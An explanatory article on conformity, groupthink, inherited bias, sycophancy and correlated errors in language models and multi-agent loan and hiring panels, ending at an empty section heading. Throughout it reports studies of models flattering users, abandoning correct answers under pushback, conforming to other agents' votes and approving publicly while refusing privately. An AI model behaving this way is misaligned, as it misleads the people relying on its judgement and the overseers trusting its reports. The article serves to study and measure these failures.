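# Groupthink and conformity in machines that learn from human data

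## How a group of AI agents can come to share a wrong answer

Conformity means changing an answer or an action to match what others say or do. Groupthink, a narrower idea, is the psychologist Irving Janis's term for the poor decisions a close group makes when its wish for agreement displaces critical appraisal. Both ideas come from research on people, and researchers now apply them to groups of AI programs that exchange messages and sometimes agree on something false. These programs learned from human writing and human judgements, so they may in some cases have picked up human failings along with the language. But programs can also agree on a wrong answer without any contact, in which case conformity is not the cause. Telling these cases apart takes some knowledge of how the programs work.

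### Language models and their training

A language model (often "large language model", or LLM) is a program that developers train to predict what comes next in large amounts of text, then train further to answer requests. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Given the words "The applicant missed three payments, so the bank", the model computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It usually picks with some randomness, so the same model can give different answers to the same question.

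Training has two main stages. In the first, pre-training, developers run the model through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). When the model fails to predict the next word in a text, the training software adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to make the correct word a little more probable.

The principle is ordinary curve-fitting, which *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) introduces with a coin. If a coin lands heads 17 times in 20 tosses, the probability of that count is only about 0.001 for a fair coin, but about 0.24 for a coin that lands heads 85% of the time. The fitted estimate is therefore 85%. Similarly, if lenders in the training text refused 17 of 20 applicants of a certain kind, the best-fitting prediction for the next such applicant is an 85% chance of refusal, whether or not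 the lenders had good reasons.

After pre-training the model can continue a text, but it has no particular tendency to do what a user asks. The second stage, post-training, supplies that. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the best-known method, sets out three steps:

- Developers adapt the model to the format of question and answer by training it on examples of requests with suitable replies.
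- They collect human preferences, typically by showing people two replies and asking which is better, and train a separate "reward model" to predict those preferences. Human ratings are slow and expensive to gather, and the reward model can stand in for the raters millions of times over.
- They train the language model by trial and error (reinforcement learning) to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

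For mathematics and programming, developers now also use rewards based on checks a computer can run, such as whether a proof or a piece of code is correct. Loan decisions cannot be checked this way, because it may take years to learn whether a borrower repays, and nobody learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid. In such areas, a model's behaviour depends more on what people wrote and which replies people preferred.

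### From a model to a group of agents

An agent is a language model set to act on a task by reading messages or data and producing decisions. The model does nothing until it receives a prompt, which is the text it is given. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether agents discriminate, includes a realistic lending prompt that begins "You are an automated loan underwriting assistant". The prompt then asks for a decision on the application and an interest-rate tier from 1 (the best rate) to 5 (the highest). The rest of it gives the applicant's details.

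Some writers define "agent" more narrowly. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) reserve the word for a model that runs in a loop, planning a step, taking it with whatever tools it has, observing the result and repeating. Researchers who study group decisions tend to use the word more loosely, and usually count a model that reads one file and returns one verdict.

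A multi-agent system consists of several agents whose outputs become inputs to one another. For example, agent A writes a paragraph recommending approval, and ordinary software copies it into agent B's prompt, perhaps under the heading "Reviewer A's opinion". B's next output then depends on that paragraph as it does on the rest of the prompt. The agents might instead read and write a shared document, with the same effect. B has no other access to A, so it receives no tone of voice, and no information about A's reputation unless somebody wrote it into the prompt. An experimenter can therefore replace A's opinion with an invented one, and B will receive it in the same form.

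A single model can also write out a debate between imaginary people. One instruction in *AgentFairBench* is to simulate a panel with an advocate and a sceptical reviewer. No output passes between agents in that case, so any error the panel makes comes from one agent.

Reid and colleagues concluded from conversations with insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and startups in mid-2026 that few organisations deliberately build systems of agents that coordinate, with programming tools the main exception. Lending looks similar. *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions* (Crosman, 2026) describes a bank's first agent, which works alone on clerical tasks, gathering missing documents and verifying data for mortgage applications. However, *MASCA* (2025) proposes a multi-agent system for credit assessment.

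### Five agents and a bad loan

Suppose a bank has a panel of five AI agents review a bakery's application for a $200,000 loan to open a second shop. All five read the same file, which includes accounts showing three years of rising sales. The accounts also show that a single hotel buys two-thirds of the bread, and according to a letter near the back of the file, the hotel's contract ends in four months. All five agents approve the loan, although a careful reviewer would refuse it or at least wait.

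The loan is bad because of what the file contained when the loan was made, even if the bakery later repays it. Sound loans also sometimes fail through bad luck.

The bank wanted five reviewers because separate errors tend to cancel out. If each agent approves one bad loan in five, and their errors are independent, all five will approve about one bad loan in 3,000, and a majority will approve about 6% of bad loans. If the agents always err together, the panel will approve one bad loan in five, as a single agent would. So a unanimous verdict is strong evidence only if the agents reached it independently, and there are at least four ways they might not have.

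**They learned the same error.** Perhaps the lending decisions and business writing in the training data treat rising sales as a sign of safety and seldom mention the danger of relying on one customer. Each agent then overlooks the letter on its own. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a close parallel in which five fraud-detection agents, all adapted from one model, miss the same new type of fraud, and the system reports high confidence because they agree.

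Asking each agent alone tests whether the error depends on the group. This is easier with software than with people, because a fresh copy of an agent has no record of a discussion unless someone puts it in the prompt. If all five still approve, the group was not needed to produce the error. That result does not show that the error came from human data, because the agents may share an instruction to favour growing firms, or the letter may be buried in the file where any reader would miss it. Changing the instruction and moving the letter to the first page would test both explanations. Trying a different model would show whether the error is specific to one product, but models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so an error that persists could still come from that text.

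A group of AI agents can come to share a wrong answer when each changes its answer after seeing the others'. For example, an agent might refuse a loan when it reads the file alone, but approve it after reading four other agents' approvals. This is conformity, as in Solomon Asch's line experiment, where people went along with a group's plainly wrong answers. Reid and colleagues connect conformity in AI agents with sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy.

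A test for this keeps the agent, the instruction and the file fixed, and varies only what the agent is told the others said. The prompt reports four approvals in one run, four refusals in another and an even split in a third. If the verdict changes with the reports, they are influencing it. But changing one's mind is often sensible. If a colleague points out the letter about the hotel, an agent that switches to refusal has responded to a good reason. So the cleanest version of the test reports only the verdicts, and a separate version adds the arguments.

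When agents decide in sequence, early mistakes can sway later votes. Suppose each agent sees the votes cast before its own. The first two approve, one because it misread the file and the other because of the randomness in every output. The third would have refused based on the file alone, but it sees two approvals in its prompt and approves too. The fourth sees three approvals and the fifth sees four. The last votes look like growing support, though they may add no new judgement of the file. Economists call this pattern herding, and they call it an information cascade when each decider sets aside its own evidence because the earlier choices outweigh it.

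An experimenter can test whether voting order decides the outcome by varying it. If the panel refuses the loan when the third agent votes first but approves it when that agent votes third, the order decided the outcome. This comparison needs agents that differ in some way. Five copies of one model with the same prompt are interchangeable, so any change in the result after reordering them is due to chance. With identical agents, the experimenter can instead write the first two votes by hand and see how the rest vote, or split the file so that only one agent has the hotel's letter. Splitting the file reveals more, because it shows whether the letter, the one piece of evidence that matters, ever influences the decision.

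**Some agents held doubts that the discussion suppressed.** This explanation is the closest to Janis's theory, in which members of a close group keep their misgivings to themselves. For a program, "doubt" has to be shorthand for an observable pattern, in which the agent refuses the loan when the group won't see its answer but approves it when the group will.

One test for conformity compares an agent's private answers with its public ones. Partway through the discussion, the experimenter copies an agent with everything it has read so far. Both copies get the same question, but the first is told that the other reviewers will see its reply, and the second is told that they won't. Psychologists can't copy a person this way, so in this respect the evidence from software could be cleaner than the evidence from people. It is also harder to interpret. The private answer is still a response to a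 prompt and isn't necessarily what the agent "really" concluded, and a small difference in wording might be enough to make the two answers differ. The two prompts should therefore be identical except for what they say about the audience.

### Why one test is not enough

These explanations can all be partly true of the same panel. Two agents may have learned to overlook the letter, a third may follow them because they spoke first, and the other two may approve in public while answering "refuse" in private. Because outputs vary from run to run, a single trial of any test is weak evidence.

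Repeated runs can show roughly how much the group affects an agent's answer. In an invented example, an agent asked alone 100 times approves a bakery's loan 30 times, but after reading four approvals it approves 90 times. The agent's own leaning accounts for about 30 of those approvals, and the reported votes account for the other 60. If a copy of the agent asked privately refuses in 25 of the 100 runs while the public one approves, then in those runs the discussion changed what the agent posted but not what it answered outside the group. Without the answers that agents give alone, researchers can't make this calculation or tell whether a unanimous panel was persuaded or agreed from the start.

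In their 2026 study, Reid and colleagues use a coarser division, splitting "false consensus" into a structural pathway, in which agents share a model, training or prompts, and a dynamic one, in which agents move toward the apparent consensus. The dynamic pathway would include following a majority, following whoever voted first and keeping quiet in public, which makes it too broad for a bank deciding what to repair.

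If the agents learned the same error, the bank needs reviewers with different models and instructions, or an outside check, such as a rule that flags any firm with one dominant customer. Adding a sixth copy of the same agent would not help, and neither would hiding the agents' answers from one another, a standard precaution against conformity. The bank would still get the same five approvals, and they would look more trustworthy because the agents had not influenced one another.

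If the agents conform, the right precaution is to collect a first verdict from each agent before any of them sees another's. Buying five different models would not be enough, since each could still conform to the other four. If the order of voting caused the problem, the bank can have the agents vote at the same time, or change the order from case to case so that no single agent always votes first.

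If agents are suppressing doubts, private ballots or an agent assigned to play devil's advocate can bring out their objections. But a devil's advocate will object to sound loans as well as bad ones, because it is prompted to. The bank would benefit from first comparing the agents' private and public answers to find out whether any of them withheld an objection.

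## How human bias passes from data into machine decisions

An agent can be biased before it reads anything from another agent. Inherited bias is a systematic lean in a machine's decisions that comes from human text, labels, past decisions or ratings. It is one way the bank's five loan reviewers could share an error without having influenced one another.

Human bias can enter a model through the text it learns from, through records of human judgements that it learns to predict, or through ratings of its replies. The evidence on ratings is the most disputed, and the measurements published in 2026 partly conflict.

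### Associations in ordinary text

In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) looked for human prejudices in word embeddings, an older technology than today's chatbots. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, 300 in this case, which software calculates from the words that tend to appear near it. Words used in similar contexts get similar lists. The researchers used embeddings that others had computed from about 840 billion words of web pages.

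They adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people sort words into paired categories. An embedding has no reaction time, so the similarity between two lists of numbers takes its place. To check whether male names go with careers and female names with family, the test runs as follows:

1. Take eight male names, eight female names, eight career words ("salary", "office") and eight family words ("home", "wedding").
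2. For each name, compute its average similarity to the career words and subtract its average similarity to the family words. The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles.
3. Subtract the female names' mean score from the male names' mean score, and divide by the standard deviation of all sixteen scores. The result is the effect size.
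4. Regroup the sixteen names into two sets of eight in every possible way, and count how often the regrouped names give a gap as large as the real one.

The effect size for the web text was 1.81, and fewer than one regrouping in a thousand matched it. In the human version of the test, with 38,797 people, the effect size was 0.72. The two numbers can't be compared directly because, as Caliskan and colleagues warn, the "subjects" of their test are words. With two equal groups the measure can't exceed 2, so 1.81 means that the scores of the male and female names hardly overlap. The human and machine results had the same direction on this test and on others. For example, female words were closer to the arts than to mathematics, and European-American names were closer to pleasant words than African-American names were.

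The same method also recovers facts. Across 50 occupations, the strength of an occupation's association with female words had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of its workers who were women. Bias is hard to keep out of systems that learn from text because an accurate description of the workforce and a prejudice about women are both patterns in which words occur together, and the procedure does not separate them. The strong link between "nurse" and "she" reflects who works as a nurse, but it is a poor reason to turn down a male applicant.

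### From associations to hiring decisions

Embeddings don't make decisions, so a test of real harm has to look at systems that do. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested the hiring decisions of fourteen language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They adapted a method from economics in which researchers send employers fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Each model received a real job posting and one candidate's profile, with instructions to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview. The candidates were matched in pairs with the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. Each model judged 24,024 pairs, with the randomness in its output turned off.

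The gap depends only on pairs in which one candidate got the interview and the other didn't. GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, selected only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443, a difference of 510 pairs, or 2.12% of the total. This bias was similar in size to that of human recruiters, who favoured White names by 1.6 percentage points in the field study that served as the template. That study sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American firms.

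Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black names, by between 0.4 and 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results are weak enough to be due to chance, given how many models the researchers tested. Gender followed the same pattern. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models with gender results favoured women, by as much as 5.8 points.

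Gao and colleagues think changes in post-training explain the reversal. That is plausible, but they tested finished products rather than the same model before and after post-training, and their evidence about the earlier period comes from one model. The later models presumably learned from much of the same web text, with much the same associations. If so, a test of the text would have predicted the wrong direction of bias for most of them.

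In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, a company that sells AI screening software to employers, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers. An audit of general-purpose models that give one-word answers can't show how a commercial product treats a full application.

### Learning to predict a biased record

Bias enters more directly when a program learns to predict human judgements. Suppose a bank trains one on twenty years of its loan officers' decisions. The program learns what the officers did, whether or not they had good reasons. If they turned down sound applicants from one district, the program can score perfectly on records it has never seen and still repeat every unfair refusal. Deleting the district from the files may not help, because the program can infer it from an employer's name or a shop's address.

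It is hard to tell which past decisions about real loans were wrong. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, used a task with known right answers. They showed 50 people arrays of twelve faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. The faces were computer blends of a sad and a happy expression, so the researchers knew the true average. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53.08% of the time.

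The researchers then used the 5,000 human answers to train a program called a neural network to classify the arrays. They tested it on 300 new arrays, again half of them sad, and it classified 65.33% of them as "more sad". When they trained the same kind of network on the true averages instead, it was 96% accurate and showed almost no bias, so the bias came from the human labels, not the network's design.

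Next, 50 new people did the task. On each trial they gave their own answer, saw the network's answer and could then change theirs. They switched on about a third of the trials where the network's answer differed from theirs. The share of their first answers that were "more sad" also rose, from 50.72% in the first block of trials to 61.44% in the last. They gave these first answers before seeing the network's answer for that array, so they had learned the bias and were applying it themselves.

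In a parallel chain without AI, a second group of people took the network's place. They studied the first group's answers and then judged new arrays. A third group saw the second group's answers.

| Share of arrays called "more sad" (correct share: 50%) | Chain with the network | People only |
|---|---|---|
| First group of people | 53.08% | 53.08% |
| Network, or second group, after learning from their answers | 65.33% | 54.8% |
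| New people, before seeing anyone else's answers | 49.9% | 50.6% |
| New people, while seeing those answers | 56.3% | 51.45% |

In the human chain, bias did not increase by a statistically significant amount at either later step. One reason is that the second group had little extra bias to pass on, but the label also mattered. When the researchers presented the network's answers as another person's, people drifted less, ending at 55.28%. When they presented the human answers as an AI's, people drifted to 54.6%, although the same answers had produced no clear drift under their true label. Glickman and Sharot suggest that people thought the AI was better at the task, which would make learning from it reasonable.

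In a separate experiment, people estimated what share of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. A program that was always correct made their estimates more accurate, and one that exaggerated the share made their estimates more biased. The two effects were equally strong, but people believed the accurate program had influenced them more. A third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, whose pictures of a "financial manager" showed White men 85% of the time. After viewing these pictures, people picked a White man as the most likely financial manager in 38.2% of trials, up from 32.4%. A control group that looked at abstract patterns didn't pick White men more often afterward.

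### Why a small lean can grow

The network amplified the first group's bias rather than just copying it. A program that copied the group exactly would have answered "more sad" about 53% of the time, a lean of 3 points, but the network's lean was 15 points. Its training only reduced the number of wrong predictions, which is enough to amplify a bias. Suppose the labels are random apart from a slight lean, so that 53% of them are "sad" whatever the faces look like. A program that also answers "sad" 53% of the time, at random, will match the labels in 0.53 × 0.53 + 0.47 × 0.47 of cases, or 50.2%. A program that always answers "sad" will match them in 53%. Since always answering "sad" produces fewer errors, training pushes a network towards it, and a 3-point lean becomes a 50-point one.

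Glickman and Sharot tested this case, and the network did call every array sad. They also tested the opposite case, taking the true labels and switching 3% of them to "sad". The faces still predicted almost every label, so a general lean towards "sad" helped little, and the network's bias stayed at exactly 3 points. Labels from real people fell between these two cases. They were right only 63% of the time, so for many arrays the faces were a weak guide to the label and the overall lean could determine the network's answer.

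The network was also slightly more accurate than the people it learned from, at 66%. Averaging over thousands of inconsistent answers removes some of the noise in human judgement, but not a bias that most people share. A bank that checked only accuracy would have seen an improvement and missed the bias.

Software can exaggerate a human bias when it turns a probability into a decision. If loan officers refused 53 of every 100 borderline applicants from some district, a model that gives the next such applicant a 53% chance of refusal matches their refusal rate. But if the bank's software always takes the likelier answer, it refuses all of the next 100. A language model that picks its words with some randomness would stay nearer to 53. Turning off the randomness makes decisions consistent and easier to audit, but it can also make a slight bias absolute in close cases.

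The effect extends beyond faces. According to *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018), Zhao and colleagues found in 2017 that image-labelling programs showed more gender bias than the images and labels they were trained on.

### Ratings that reward agreement

Ratings can pass on a human weakness even when the data contains no false statements. If raters tend to prefer replies that agree with the user, training a model to earn high ratings also trains it to agree, which results in sycophancy.

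Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether people prefer replies that match the user's beliefs, using 15,000 comparisons from a public set of human ratings. They used a language model to describe each pair by 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or assertive, and then fitted a statistical model to see which features predicted the rater's choice. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors, but its effect was modest. No single feature changed a reply's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favored truthful replies.

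The researchers also tested the reward model behind the assistant Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a sycophantic reply above a truthful one 95% of the time. This comparison favored the sycophantic replies, which were the most persuasive of thousands of attempts, while the truthful ones corrected the mistake without explaining it. When the truthful replies included an explanation, they usually scored higher, though the sycophantic ones still won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

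Newer measurements make raters' preference for agreeable replies look weaker and more dependent on who the raters are. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) counted agreement as sycophantic only where the user's claim called for correction. In three sets of ratings, the preferred reply was more often the more agreeable one, but only by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 points, and ties were the most common outcome. Much of the preference concerned true claims, where agreeing is right. When users made mistaken moral or personal claims, however, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two replies, favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, but raters in a set built to capture diverse values across five countries leaned slightly against it.

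A weak preference can still have a large effect, for much the same reason as with the faces. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when it will. In an idealised version of the training, each possible reply ends up with a probability proportional to

original probability × e^(pressure × reward),

where "pressure" stands for how hard the training pushes towards high reward. Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user in 40% of its replies, and the reward gives agreeing replies twice the weight of correcting ones. The balance goes from 40:60 to 80:60, and the model now agrees 57% of the time. With four times the weight, it agrees 73% of the time. If correcting replies get the double weight instead, agreement falls to 25%. A model that never agreed with the mistake in the first place gives the training nothing to multiply.

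Selecting replies by reward score can increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on which kind of reply the reward favours. Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models and found that, on roughly 30–40% of prompts containing a user's mistake, replies that agreed with the mistake scored higher on average than replies that corrected it. When the researchers generated many replies to each of these prompts and kept the top-scoring one, sycophancy rose with the number of replies. The same procedure reduced sycophancy on the remaining prompts.

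OpenAI may have accidentally made ChatGPT more sycophantic by training it on users' feedback. On 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the changes had weakened the main reward signal, according to the company's account in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*. Users may well reward flattery with their clicks. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* cites a 2026 study in *Science* in which sycophantic replies increased people's trust in the AI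 and their preference for it. But the update changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't establish that the clicks caused the sycophancy.

### How much of sycophancy comes from ratings?

Perhaps less than most accounts assume. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, took three families of models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training, and ran three tests of sycophancy on every copy. Averaged over the three families, the scores were:

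| Test (higher is more sycophantic) | After pre-training | After training on example replies | After training on preferences | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer when the user argues | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Takes the user's side on matters of opinion | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Protects the user's self-image when giving advice | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

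The big increases in sycophancy on the second and third tests came when developers trained the models on example requests and replies, before any preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that much of the responsibility lies with developers, who choose the examples, rather than with the people who rate replies.

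These results may not carry over to systems like the one Sharma and colleagues studied, because the models learned directly from pairs of preferred and rejected replies, without a separate reward model. The example replies may also carry the influence of ratings indirectly, if models that had already been through ratings training wrote some of them. Even so, the finding fits the 2023 work, in which Sharma and colleagues saw that sycophancy was already present in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began and that further training increased some forms of it.

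Part of the disagreement arises because "sycophancy" is used for two different behaviours. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models multiple-choice questions and measured the probability each model assigned to each option. In one version, the prompt included a claim about the answer, such as a professor's statement that it was B. In the other, the user objected after the model had answered.

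Claims in the prompt already swayed models that had only been through pre-training, and claims from a professor swayed them more than claims from a stranger known to be unreliable. Post-training often changed the strength of these effects but seldom their order. Merely mentioning that B was one of the options had at least half the effect of the professor's statement, so some of the effect isn't deference. When the user objected with only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", however, the pre-trained models mostly kept their answers. Every model that had been through post-training gave up correct answers more often, including those whose post-training used only example replies.

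This can be consistent with the first row of the table, where the pre-trained models did worst, because the users in that test offered arguments and citations, and a model may yield to an argument but not to bare disagreement. The difference matters for agents in a group, which sometimes see only one another's votes and sometimes also see reasons. Separate experiments test whether training on instructions makes agents more likely to follow a majority.

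Sycophancy can also arise without a rater. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user just before the question, as assistants with a memory feature may do, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of about 7 points across 14 models. Because the increase came from the prompt, a developer could remove it without retraining the model.

### Trained on human data, so biased like humans?

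Some leanings that a model acquires in pre-training persist after post-training. Yao and colleagues compared how claims ranked in influence before and after post-training, and the order was the same in 196 of 200 comparisons. This persistence is the best argument for assuming, without measuring, that a model shares the biases of the people it learned from.

But the inference fails too often to replace a test. On race in hiring, it holds for GPT-3.5-turbo but for no later model in the audit. OpenAI's models favoured White names by 2.12 points in 2023 and Black names by 0.61 points in 2024, and showed no measurable gap in March 2026. Training on preferences doesn't always make models more compliant either. In one of the model families that Yao and colleagues tested, it made models less likely to abandon a correct answer when the user objected. The size of a bias is no easier to guess than its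 direction. The network that judged faces had five times the bias of the people who trained it, and its bias persisted, whereas theirs mostly faded after the first few dozen trials.

A reversed bias may still come from people. If post-training reversed the hiring gap, someone chose the examples, raters or instructions that reversed it, perhaps while trying to remove the original bias. An applicant rejected because of either bias would have the same complaint. A bank therefore can't tell which applicants a model might treat unfairly just by knowing where its training data came from. It would have to test the model it uses with matched applications, and test again when the vendor updates it.

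## Shared errors among models that never communicate

Correlated error means that models with no contact give the same wrong answer more often than chance predicts. In studies of it, each model answers alone and researchers compare the answers afterwards, so conformity can't explain the agreement. It is hard to tell whether the models learned the same mistake from the same human data or the question would mislead almost any reader.

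### How many votes is a panel worth?

The usual case for asking several reviewers goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet. In 1785 he showed that if voters judge independently and each is more often right than wrong, their majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. Take 11 voters who are each right with probability 2/3. The chance that exactly k of them are right is

C(11, k) × (2/3)^k × (1/3)^(11−k),

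where C(11, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of 11. Adding up the cases from k = 6 to k = 11 gives about 0.88, so the majority is right 88% of the time. If the eleven always err together, the majority is right 67% of the time, the same as a single voter.

Real panels fall somewhere in between. The correlation between two voters' errors is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both voters always err on the same cases. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a formula from survey statistics to convert k correlated voters into an equivalent number of independent ones:

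effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where r is the average correlation between pairs. With 11 voters and r = 0.4, the result is 11/5, or 2.2 votes. No panel with that correlation can exceed 1/r, or 2.5 votes, however many members it has.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that the formula describes how well errors cancel in an average. A majority vote can behave differently. Suppose the eleven voters are all right or all wrong together in 40% of cases and judge independently in the rest. Their correlation is 0.4, so by the formula they count as 2.2 independent votes. But their majority is right 79% of the time, compared with 74% for three independent voters.

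Kohli tested nine models from seven developers, most of them released in 2024 or 2025. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with roughly 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The nine models together scored 72.0%, and the best single model scored 71.8%.

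A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automated product labelling, 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6 effective votes, but the panel beat every individual judge.

### Agreement on wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of correlated error, covering more than 350 models. For each pair of models, Kim and colleagues took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong option. They didn't use simple agreement because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right.

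On HELM, a public leaderboard run by Stanford, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. On Hugging Face's public leaderboard, 349 models had answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options, and the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well CVs fitted job descriptions, and their ratings tended to differ from human ratings in the same direction.

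Pairs of models from the same company, or with the same architecture, shared more errors. So did pairs of more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two. Shared errors also lead a model to overrate weaker models when it grades their answers, because it marks as correct the mistakes it would have made itself.

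Later studies found much the same. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured how often every model fails on the same question, since voting cannot produce a correct answer that no model gave. The pool contained 67 models on sale in mid-2026, ranging from small ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2%.

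This number can't be calculated from pairwise correlations alone. Three models that are each wrong half the time can have zero correlation in every pair and still all fail on the same quarter of the questions, or never all fail on the same question. But seventeen cases is a small count, and a wrong answer key or a misread answer would also make every model appear to fail.

Multiple-choice tests can hide shared failures, because in a large pool some model will usually pick the right option by luck. Chen gave the models the same 79 graduate-level science questions with and without answer options. When options were given, each question was answered correctly by at least one model, but all the models failed on ten questions when the options were removed.

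It is tempting to assume that a second model from a different developer would catch the first one's mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why the benefit can be small. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

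Two models that each accept 20% of false claims would both accept 4% of them if their errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.3, they would both accept 8.8%. Lowering the correlation reduces only the additional 4.8 percentage points. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models, using simple classifiers to label claims true or false from each model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

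### When every employer uses a similar model

Correlated errors can also matter when the models serve different organisations. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each ranked the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings were random and independent, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75^20) would be expected to get no interviews. When the firms ranked applicants with language models, about 20% got none.

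The 20% figure shows how far the models' rankings overlap, not how often they are wrong, and some of the rejected applicants may have been poor candidates. Twenty perfect evaluators would all pick the same top quarter and reject the other 75%, and twenty copies of one bad model would also reject 75% unanimously.

The simulation also leaves out competition for staff. In a second version, each of 30 firms could hire one person from a pool of 60, so applicants with several offers had to turn some down. Those who found work got jobs they liked better when all the firms used one model, because the favoured applicants had more offers. The firms did worst in that case, because applicants whom people had rated highly were less likely to be hired. Firms did best with the newest models. These made more correlated errors than a random selection of models, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss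 of diversity.

When many decision-makers rely on one algorithm, researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture", after the farming term. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan set out the theory in 2021. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) reports that Kleinberg and Raghavan showed a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave everyone worse off than noisier, independent judgements would.

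In a hypothetical example, two firms each hire one person from a pool with a single outstanding candidate, and a coin toss decides which firm chooses first. An algorithm available to both firms identifies her 70% of the time. Each firm's own recruiters identify her only 50% of the time, but independently of the other firm's. When the algorithm or a firm's recruiters miss her, they rank her far down the list.

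| Firm's method | Chance of hiring her if the rival uses the algorithm | Chance of hiring her if the rival uses recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 35% | 52.5% |
| Recruiters | 32.5% | 37.5% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and each hires her 35% of the time. If both had kept their recruiters, each would have hired her 37.5% of the time. With the algorithm, the second firm repeats the first firm's mistake instead of judging her independently.

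*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) disputes the theory, arguing that a shared algorithm could be as accurate as a set of separate ones because it could combine many independent estimates itself. A shared algorithm of this kind did best in the simulations the paper describes. But this approach requires independent estimates, and the leaderboard results suggest that language models may not provide many.

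Cohen and colleagues describe a case where more models would not help. Suppose one qualified applicant in 1,000 belongs to an unusual group, and several banks train models on the same 1,000 records. The records have a 37% chance of containing nobody from the group. Every model may then reject members of the group, and retraining on the same records would add no evidence about them.

### Shared errors in forecasting

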